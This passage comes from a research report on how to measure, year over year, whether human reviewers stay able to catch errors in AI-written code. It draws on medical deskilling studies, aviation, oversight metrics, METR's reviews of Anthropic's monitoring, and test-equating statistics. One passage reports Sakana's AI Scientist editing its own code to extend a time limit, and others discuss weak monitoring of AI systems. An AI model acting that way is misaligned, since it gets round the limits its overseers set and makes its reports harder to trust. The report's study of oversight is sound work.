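Neither Norwegian group found significantly fewer polyps after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse. The confidence interval for this group's detection rate in the last phase runs from about 23% to 31%, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

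Both studies could still be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may search more actively again once they know none will come. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so a loss lasting only a few weeks might not show in their average results.

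The difference may also lie in what the researchers counted. The Norwegian measure ignores polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss. If reliance on AI mainly causes doctors to miss these small polyps, the effect would appear in the Polish measure but not the Norwegian one. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in Poland did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these were so rare that the study could not exclude a fall of nearly half. Another possible explanation is that AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more, so they may never have relied on it.

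*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. It matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

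The matching may not have worked well either. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without AI and 0.7% of those with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers argue that AI is unlikely to affect the detection of such large growths, so the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. They also think the studies of deskilling differ too much to support a definite conclusion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

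All of these studies would have been easier to interpret with a group of doctors who never used AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a much larger American study that had one. The Veterans Health Administration gave AI devices to 42 randomly chosen facilities and compared them with 97 others. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere, so changes that affected every facility cannot explain the rise. A similar control group in Poland would have shown how much the suspension of screening mattered. But the American study did not test doctors without AI after they had used it, and its first author, Jason Dominitz, regards deskilling as an open question.

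### Better detection with AI and worse without it

The strongest evidence that AI can improve detection in everyday work comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The trial included 105,915 women who had mammograms in 2021 and 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. For half of them, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read the images and helped them look for cancer. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

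According to the medical reference service epocrates, the AI-supported readings detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. In both groups, 1.5% of healthy women received a false alarm, so the radiologists with AI did not catch more cancers merely by flagging more women.

To calculate these catch rates, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, as the cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the catch rates, these figures imply the following totals.

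| Cancers per 1,000 women | Found at screening | Found before the next screening | Total known |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 6.4 | 1.55 | 8.0 |
| Two radiologists without AI | 5.0 | 1.76 | 6.7 |

Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. The lower total in the group screened without AI suggests that some of the cancers the two radiologists missed had still not been found by the next screening. If that group also had 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women, the radiologists caught about 62% of them, not 73.8%. Some of the extra cancers found with AI may have been growing too slowly to cause harm. A software company that learns about missed faults only from its customers will also overestimate its reviewers' catch rate, because some missed faults will not yet have been found.

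The Swedish and Polish results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose reviewers catch 74% of errors on their own. After some years with an AI tool, they catch only 64% by themselves, but the tool catches half of the errors they miss, so together they catch 82%. The tool would need to catch only 28% of the missed errors to offset the reviewers' ten-point decline. The organisation would see better results every year until the tool failed or encountered a kind of error it could not detect. Then 36 of every 100 errors would escape, compared with 26 before anyone used the tool. Gan and Gan's model explains why an organisation might accept a decline in its reviewers' own skill in return for better combined results.

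None of these studies shows both an improvement with AI and a decline without it. The Swedish trial did not test whether radiologists who had used AI became worse at reading scans without it. The Polish study measured the same doctors with and without AI, but even with AI they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before AI was introduced.

Budzyń and colleagues also note that a trial comparing AI-assisted and unaided examinations will exaggerate the benefit of AI if doctors who regularly use AI do worse without it and the same doctors examine the control group. An organisation that compares assisted and unaided reviews in the same month has the same problem. It needs to measure unaided detection before introducing the tool, because it cannot get that baseline later.

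### Pilots and recent practice

Airlines have relied on automation for much longer than hospitals have used AI. Gan and Gan summarise research on how automation has affected pilots' ability to fly by hand. In a simulator study, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on cockpit automation retained their skill at controlling the aircraft better than they retained the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. Reviewing code or research consists almost entirely of thinking, so the skills it requires may be closer to those that faded more.

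Two other studies examined the role of practice. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling in simulator tests was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, and found that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. These comparisons do not prove that practice caused the difference, since pilots who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with. They do suggest that years of experience are a poor guide to a reviewer's current skill, and that an organisation should record how much unaided work each reviewer has done recently.

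In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. Later that year, a working group of government and industry experts also recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise it.

Three years later, the inspector general of the Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice or whether the advice had worked. An existing rule requires airline pilots to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, but that does not measure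 how well they cope when the automation fails.

### Skills that people never acquire

The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their work before anyone measured the effect of automation. New reviewers may learn theirs with AI from the start. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how this affects learning in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

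The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%, a slightly larger gap.) The AI group was not significantly faster on average. The score gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill closest to reviewing. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

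Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI, and took only two or three minutes longer than the first four. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning.

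The experiment measured what people learned in about half an hour, without retesting them later. It doesn't show whether experienced engineers forget what they know. Its results are mainly relevant to Bainbridge's concern about later generations, who never learn the work by hand.

Evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging about learners. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did no worse after the AI was removed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who trained without it. The study had only six doctors, so individual talent could explain the difference.

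In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. The researchers then recruited people through a different platform and checked screen recordings to make sure nobody used AI. An organisation that tests its reviewers remotely and merely asks them to switch off their AI tools could record steady scores for years while the reviewers' unaided ability to catch errors declined.

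### Faults that escape code review

To repeat the Polish comparison with code, a company would need to know how many faults escaped review before and after AI agents began writing the code. *Habituation at the Gate* followed people reviewing agents' code, but it counted approvals and comments rather than escaped faults. Even a complete count of escaped faults would not show whether reviewers had become worse at catching them, because the count could also rise if agents introduced more faults than people did.

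## What AI developers and regulators record now

To tell whether its reviewers are getting worse, a company has to know how many faults its AI-written code contained, how many the reviewers caught, and how both numbers changed over the years. Public data are much better on how much code AI writes than on how people check it. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (Tom's Hardware). In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found little data on the consequences of automating AI research, as opposed to its extent.

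### Disclosures by AI developers

Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It also calls code review a growing bottleneck and now uses Claude to review code that Claude wrote, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. Anthropic found in an internal analysis that automated review could have prevented about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai.

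That third is the catch rate of an AI reviewer rather than a human one, and it covers only bugs that had already got past the checks in place at the time. Suppose engineers catch 80 of 100 bugs, and Claude would have caught 7 of the 20 they missed. Claude might have caught anywhere from none to all of the other 80, so its overall catch rate could be anything from 7% to 87%. The figure is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate.

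Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on monitoring pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists reviews of pull requests among the measures that can block an action, and has a separate section on evaluations of the company's automated monitoring. These evaluations test software, and would measure human reviewers' performance only if Anthropic also recorded what its engineers did with the alerts and with the changes that raised no alert.

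Some disclosures rest on staff opinion. Chan and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's published account of the model's abilities and risks. It includes an internal survey on whether the model could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. The answers bear on how much work staff might hand over to the model, but they don't measure how many of its mistakes staff would notice.

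None of these figures measures how often human reviewers catch AI errors, let alone how that rate changes over time. Chan and colleagues described a gap in public data in March 2026, but Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind may measure this rate privately, or may have published a figure since.

### The GovAI proposal

Chan and colleagues, several of whom worked at the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 metrics that would help fill the gap. The ninth, which they call "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", comes closest to a catch rate. A company would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experimental data and logs of how someone monitored a training run. For each item it would record

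- whether a person reviewed it, and how
- how much AI systems helped with the review
- what defects it had, and how severe they were
- whether the defects came to light during review, between review and production, or after production.

The company would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find, broken down by severity. It would also separate the results by level of review, so that a quick glance doesn't count the same as a detailed audit.

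A company could use these records to divide the defects caught in review by all the defects known so far. The result can change even if the reviewers are just as good at catching defects as before. In the table, the company improves its post-review testing in the second year, which uncovers more of the defects that reviewers missed.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the sampled work | 100 | 100 |
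| Caught in review | 60 | 60 |
| Found later | 15 | 30 |
| Never found | 25 | 10 |
| Share of known faults caught in review | 80% | 67% |
| True catch rate | 60% | 60% |

A manager would see a 13-point fall and might send the reviewers for training. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the metric depends on later testing and monitoring, which may be better at finding human errors than AI errors. If so, comparing human-written and AI-written code could make the AI's code look safer than it is.

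Discovery dates let a company compare older and newer work fairly by counting only the faults found within the same period after each approval, such as six months.

Sorting by level of review can also mislead, because companies tend to review riskier work more closely. Suppose 20% of the changes that get a detailed review are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of those faults. Of the changes that get a quick review, 4% are faulty, and reviewers catch 25% of those faults. Reviewers then miss a fault in 4 of every 100 changes that get a detailed review and 3 of every 100 that get a quick one. Detailed review looks worse by this measure, although it catches more than three times the share of faults. A company could avoid this problem by choosing at random which changes get a detailed review, at least for part of its work.

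Chan and colleagues expect defects in code to be fairly easy to define, but reasonable people may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some defects appear only long after publication. Many outputs also combine human and AI work, so the company has to label which parts came from an AI system. If it counted every change with at least one AI-written line in the first year and only mostly AI-written changes in the second, it would be comparing different kinds of work. The proposed records also leave out sound work that reviewers wrongly rejected. Without this false-alarm rate, nobody could tell whether reviewers who catch more errors are better at spotting them or are just rejecting more work.

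Chan and colleagues think this metric takes the most effort of those for tracking oversight, since a company would have to build a system for tagging and tracking outputs. They rate its sensitivity as moderate to high because it could expose weak oversight. They do not single it out for confidential reporting to governments, as they do other metrics, which include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI systems to subvert research. A company could therefore follow their recommendations without sharing the most relevant measurement with anyone.

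Several of the other metrics are easier to collect but are less direct measures of how often reviewers catch errors. Time-tracking software could show how many hours researchers spend reviewing AI output, though not how hard they concentrate. Companies could survey staff on whether AI tools speed up review. A falling headcount could mean that fewer people are available to check the work, or just that the company has less money. Lists of what AI systems may do without approval would show which work no person reviews. Another metric is how often a company's oversight systems catch an AI system that testers have told to misbehave.

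None of these metrics solves the problem of comparing people over time. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a different metric, which compares AI systems with people and with teams of both. They note that participants differ in skill and that their performance is harder to reproduce than a model's.

### What outside reviewers could confirm

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and developers' claims about risk, has seen more of Anthropic's internal evidence than the public has. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Based on examples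 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This result is useful to anyone who relies on published accounts of oversight, because someone who read only the public version would have overrated the monitoring. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its conclusions, but could not measure how many planted errors the monitors or engineers would find. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but did neither.

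METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but could publish less of what it saw. The evaluators report that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

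The same work produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the earlier February 2026 edition, concluding in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

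An outside evaluator can therefore disagree with a developer in public, even about evidence that stays secret. Anthropic's stated reason for redaction would barely apply to a human catch rate, because learning that Anthropic's engineers catch, say, 70% of seeded errors would not help a competitor build a better model. The more likely objection, which Chan and colleagues foresee, is that a poor figure would be embarrassing. A company could publish only the overall rate and the method, and let an evaluator check the test items and the raw results. The evaluator would have to see both rounds of a test to confirm that they were equally hard.

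### What engineers report

Software companies outside the AI laboratories face the same problem. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and has an interest in the finding that human review is under strain.

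| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code | 82% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
| Understand the intent of AI-generated changes but not every detail | 58% |
| Mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests | 11% |
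| The organisation tracks defects that reach production | 22% |
| The organisation tracks no code review metrics | 24% |

The 22% is probably the most informative figure here, because an organisation that doesn't track escaped defects cannot calculate even the flawed rate in the earlier example. More respondents (30%) said their organisation tracks its use of AI tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text.

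Confidence is a poor guide to the catch rate. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI system's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. An engineer who misses a fault usually doesn't know it, so the miss can't lower their confidence. If the 26% fell next year, engineers might have become worse at understanding the code, which would lower the catch rate, or they might have learned how much they had been overlooking and started to read more carefully, which would raise it.

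Workload is also ambiguous because teams can respond to it differently. When AI agents double the number of changes, a team can keep reading each one closely, and then a queue builds up and the engineers complain about a bottleneck. If the team skims instead, the queue disappears but the catch rate falls. Kerner quotes CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, as saying that people do skim because changes have become too large to read line by line. If he is right, some of the teams with the weakest reviews may report no bottleneck.

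Gill also describes how CodeRabbit tracks the defects that each of its own engineers introduces. Most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review, but engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review must have their changes reviewed until their record improves. These figures cover the people who submit code. To assess its reviewers, the company would also have to record who approved each defective change and how many defects each reviewer stopped.

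### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act sets the most direct legal duties on human oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", give them support, and monitor how the system operates.

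Neither article says how an organisation should establish that its overseers are competent, or how often. A hospital could cite a radiologist's qualifications and a training course from three years ago without measuring how many of the AI's errors the radiologist catches. Airport screeners in Europe, by contrast, must retrain when their catch rate falls below a minimum. The Act requires organisations to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, but in most cases the minimum is only six months. An organisation that deleted its logs after that could not compare them with the following year's.

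Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. An organisation that plans its first round of tests around a legal deadline should check the Act's current amended text.

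Both articles will mostly not cover engineers who review AI-written code at an AI company, whatever the date, because writing software is not in itself one of the high-risk uses. The law therefore helps least with the kind of review on which Chan and colleagues want better data.

In the United States, the main federal guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight and the proficiency of the people who operate AI systems. "Assess" goes further than the EU's "necessary competence" because it implies that somebody checks. But NIST lets each organisation choose the method, the pass mark and how often to assess.

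ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, similarly requires organisations that adopt it to make sure their staff are competent and to carry out internal audits at planned intervals, but lets them decide what to measure. An organisation could measure the share of AI errors its reviewers catch, or the percentage of reviewers who have completed a training module, and an auditor could accept either. European standards bodies have also been drafting standards to support the AI Act, including one on human oversight. That standard may be the easiest place to introduce a recurring test of reviewers, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

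Writing such a test into a standard would still be hard. Gaube and colleagues warn that the legal criteria for human oversight are difficult to make measurable, and that the usual evaluation methods may not work for the mix of people, technology and organisation involved.

### Frameworks for describing oversight

Gaube and colleagues offer a template that an organisation could use in the meantime. They define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. People may take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. A catch rate measures how well people detect errors. Outperforming either alone also requires a low false-alarm rate, because overriding correct outputs worsens the joint performance.

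The framework has several layers of oversight. In the radiology example, a radiologist corrects errors in individual reports, other people look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. A long-run record of reviewers' performance would belong in the middle layer, where people compare many cases, because a single case can't show a decline.

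For each layer, the organisation uses the template to describe the overseers' skills, authority and duties, the results it expects, and how often monitoring takes place. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles revealed that two overseers might each leave a decision to the other. Finding out whether either overseer would spot an unfair rejection requires a test, and an organisation could fill in every field without running one. The template has a place for measurable results, such as reduced error rates, where a catch rate and the date of the last test would fit.

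In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh are more doubtful that reviewers can do what organisations expect of them. They argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what an AI agent can do, observe what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They want the organisations that deploy agents to give overseers time, training and authority, and to secure access to records and independent review after failures.

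If they are right, a low catch rate may not be the reviewers' fault. An engineer who sees only an agent's final output will miss a shortcut the agent took, however skilled the engineer is. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, a research system from Sakana AI. When some of its experiments ran over a time limit in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer would need to see the edit to catch this. If an organisation started showing reviewers the agent's full record of actions, its catch rate might rise for that reason alone, so it should record what reviewers could see in each round of measurement.

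Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. The laboratory designs the tasks so that it can rerun them on later versions of the agents and track how performance changes. It could also give its own scientists a similar set of stored agent outputs each year, some with known errors, and track how many of the errors they catch.

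## Designing a measure that stays comparable across years

The 1986 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States, recorded large falls in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*). An expert panel blamed changes in the test's design and administration, though one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, thought the falls were real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*). When the assessors tested again in 1988, scores returned to their 1984 level. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that the most likely cause was that the assessors had asked the 1984 questions in a different context. They advised, "When measuring change,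 do not change the measure" (quoted in Rothman, 1990, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*).

A company that tests the people who review its AI-written code has to keep part of the test fixed and renew the rest. If it used the same errors for ten years, it would end up testing reviewers on mistakes that no current AI agent makes. But if it replaced all the errors every year, it could not tell whether a drop in scores came from weaker reviewers or harder errors. NAEP made a similar choice after redesigning its tests in 1984, continuing a smaller version of the old assessment alongside the new one, according to the National Assessment Governing Board.

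### Errors, sound code and fixed conditions

The company first needs a list of error classes. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 126 studies and sorted the bugs into six categories. The studies most often reported functional bugs, where code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, which affect reliability, speed or maintenance. Syntax bugs have their own category, but they stop the code from running at all, so a test of reviewers can leave them out. A usable list for reviewers might be

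- faulty logic
- missing checks on input or permissions
- misuse of a library
- failures under heavy load
- automated tests that pass without testing the requirement
- code that does the wrong job because the agent misunderstood the request.

Reviewers can spot errors in the last class only if they see the original request. Reporting results by class matters because a tool may help with one class and not another, as the tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* showed.

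Severity is harder to standardise. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two severity ratings of each defect agreed only moderately, with a κ of 0.46 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) describes a way to rely less on opinion. An AI model extracts facts about each bug, supporting each with a quotation, and a fixed formula computes the severity from those facts. A company could record whether each bug loses data, whether it occurs with default settings and whether users have a workaround. If the company later changes its definition of "severe", it can recompute the grades for earlier years from the same facts.

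The test needs correct changes as well as faulty ones. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, 25 of 30 proposed changes contained planted defects and the other five were correct. Before opening each change, the researchers wrote down how they would recognise its defect. They then confirmed that this check found the defect in the changed code and not in the original. A company should copy both steps, but it needs more than five correct changes to measure false alarms, because with only five, one unusually suspicious-looking change could move the rate by 20 percentage points.

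The company then writes down the test conditions and keeps them the same in every round: the instructions, the time limit, the files and agent logs that reviewers can see, the share of changes that are faulty, and when reviewers learn their results. Each reviewer works on some changes with the usual tools and on others without them. A second group uses the tools on the changes that the first group reviewed without them, and vice versa, so that neither set of reviews has the easier errors. For the unaided reviews, the company should provide a computer with no access to AI, since some people use AI even when told not to.

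Sometimes a condition has to change, such as when a company replaces its review software. When NAEP redesigned its test in 2004, it gave both versions in the same year. NAEP reports that about 14,000 students took the old version in each subject and more than 20,000 took the new one. A company could likewise divide its reviewers at random between the old and new software for one round to measure how much the software change alone affects scores.

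### Separating the causes of change

Each cause of change needs its own comparison.

| Question | Who takes the test | Errors in the test | What a fall suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the pool changed? | A random sample of current reviewers, including new ones | Anchor items, reused from earlier rounds | The pool as a whole has become worse at catching the same errors |
| Has the task changed? | The same sample | Fresh errors from current AI output | The errors have become harder, if results on the anchor items are steady |
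| Have individuals changed? | A panel of people who return every round | Anchor items they have not seen before | These people have lost skill or are making less effort |

Results from new reviewers are especially useful for the anchor items, because new reviewers cannot remember them. Within each class, the fresh errors should be a random sample of those the company has confirmed in its recent AI-written code. If staff pick the most interesting errors instead, the fresh set may get harder each year only because the staff have become more ambitious.

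Fresh errors can later replace anchor items that have become outdated. Zwick and colleagues recommended that NAEP use new items for long-term trends only after including them in two consecutive assessments. Following the same rule, an error from the 2027 round would appear again in 2028 before the company used it as an anchor.

### Putting different tests on one scale

If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in one year's test and 60% in the next year's, the company needs to know how much harder the second test was. Calculating this is called equating. The usual approach is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each item on a common scale. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review its statistical basis. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a reviewer catches an error is

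probability of a catch = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A reviewer whose ability equals an error's difficulty has a 50% chance of catching it. If ability falls by a given amount, the odds of catching an error (catches divided by misses) shrink by the same factor for every error, easy or hard. The anchor items show how large that factor is.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the anchor items in the first year and 70% in the second. Their odds of catching an anchor item have fallen from 4 to 2.33, or by a factor of about 1.71. In the second year they also catch 60% of that year's fresh errors, for odds of 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.71 gives odds of 2.57, so the first year's reviewers would have caught about 72% of those fresh errors. Of the 20-point fall from 80% to 60%, about 8 points came from harder errors and 12 from the reviewers getting worse. This shortcut uses averages, while proper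 software fits every response separately.

"Ability" in this model includes willingness to flag, because the model uses only whether a reviewer caught each error. The company therefore also has to compare false alarms across years on a reused set of changes that contain no errors. If catches and false alarms both fall, reviewers have probably become less willing to flag changes.

Cook and Eignor (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods*, suggest that anchor items make up at least 20% of a test and resemble the rest of it in content and difficulty. They also warn that equating can correct for small differences in difficulty between tests but not large ones. If a new AI agent makes an entirely different kind of mistake, the company should start a new series for that class of error.

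Complex models need far more people than most companies have. Cook and Eignor report that the SAT, an American college admissions test, typically used 2,500 to 3,000 people per item. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods on data from 1,000 real exams. With 100 or fewer people per test, the Rasch model and a new, simpler method based on odds worked best. Assuming that two tests were equally hard was consistently worse than at least one alternative. A company's results will probably be less accurate than these, because Benton and Carroll created each pair of tests by splitting a single exam, which gave anchor items no time to leak or become outdated.

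When few people take a test, data from earlier years sometimes helps. NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026) summarises a study by Kim, Livingston and Lewis (2011), who used past equatings to support new ones with 50 or fewer people. Accuracy improved when the new test was about as hard as the old one, as in the past equatings, but fell when the new test was much harder. A company that has just switched to a much stronger AI agent is in the second situation.

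Individual anchor items can also be unstable or poorly estimated. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method that needs the anchors to stay stable only as a group. The method removes anchors whose estimates are unreliable in either period, then repeats the equating across many plausible values of the items' difficulty, so the final result includes the uncertainty in the link between two years.

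### Leaks, practice and people who leave

Anchor items become easier if reviewers discuss or remember them. To check for this, the company could divide its first-year errors into two equally hard halves, use one half every year and keep the other sealed until the third year. If reviewers then do better on the half in regular use, those items have probably leaked. Looking for leaks one item at a time rarely works. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) calculates that with about five answers to an item per period, the share correct would have to rise from 50% to 92% for the change to be detectable. AI tools can also learn the items, so the company should keep them out of its ordinary code repositories and any data a vendor may use for training.

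People who take a test repeatedly may improve because they know the format, even if every error is new to them. The company can measure this practice effect by choosing the panel at random and leaving some equally experienced reviewers untested until the second round. The difference between the two groups' scores in that round is an estimate of the effect. Withholding the answers to anchor items reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

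Turnover can hide a decline as well as cause one. Suppose 60 reviewers catch 80% of the anchor items in the first year. The 20 weakest average 70%, and the other 40 average 85%. The 20 weakest then leave, and the 40 who stay fall to 82% on the next test. If the company compares everyone from the first year with everyone who returned, it sees a rise from 80% to 82%. If it compares only the 40 who took both tests, it sees a fall of three percentage points. It should report both results, along with the first-year scores of the people who left.

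### How many errors a round needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a change when there is none and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. The number of independent reviews of seeded errors it needs in each round is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The result is about 290. But reviews by the same person are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to catch most errors and a careless one misses many. If each reviewer sees m errors and the correlation between one person's results is ρ, the company has to multiply the number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9.

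| Fall to detect | Independent reviews per round | With ten per reviewer | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 | 150 | 15 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 550 | 55 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 2,070 | 207 |

Showing each reviewer more errors helps less and less. With twenty errors each, the company still needs about 42 reviewers to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, and with fewer than 29 reviewers, no number of errors per reviewer would be enough. These figures assume that each round draws a new sample of reviewers from a larger pool. If the same reviewers return each round and the differences between them persist, those differences cancel out, and 26 reviewers with ten errors each would be enough.

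The number of different errors matters too. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran several AI review systems three times on each of eight pieces of code with planted defects. One system found the defect in 18 of 24 runs and another in 9. If all 24 runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But repeated runs on the same code usually gave the same result, and when Kwon counted each piece of code, rather than each run, as one observation, the figure rose to 11%. Kwon concluded that the experiment needed 12 to 25 pieces of code rather than more repeats.

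If all 55 reviewers in the example saw the same ten errors, the company's 550 reviews would cover only those ten. Suppose the share of reviewers who catch an error has a standard deviation of 20 points across errors. The difference in average difficulty between two sets of ten would then have a standard error of about 9 points, almost as much as the fall the company wants to detect. Anchor items avoid this problem because the same errors appear in both years. For the fresh part, the company could prepare 40 errors a year and give each reviewer a different ten, which would halve the standard error to about 4.5 points.

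Severe errors are rare, so the company should include them more often than they occur naturally and report them separately. If they made up a tenth of the 550 reviews, the company could not reliably detect even a 20-percentage-point fall in the share that reviewers catch.

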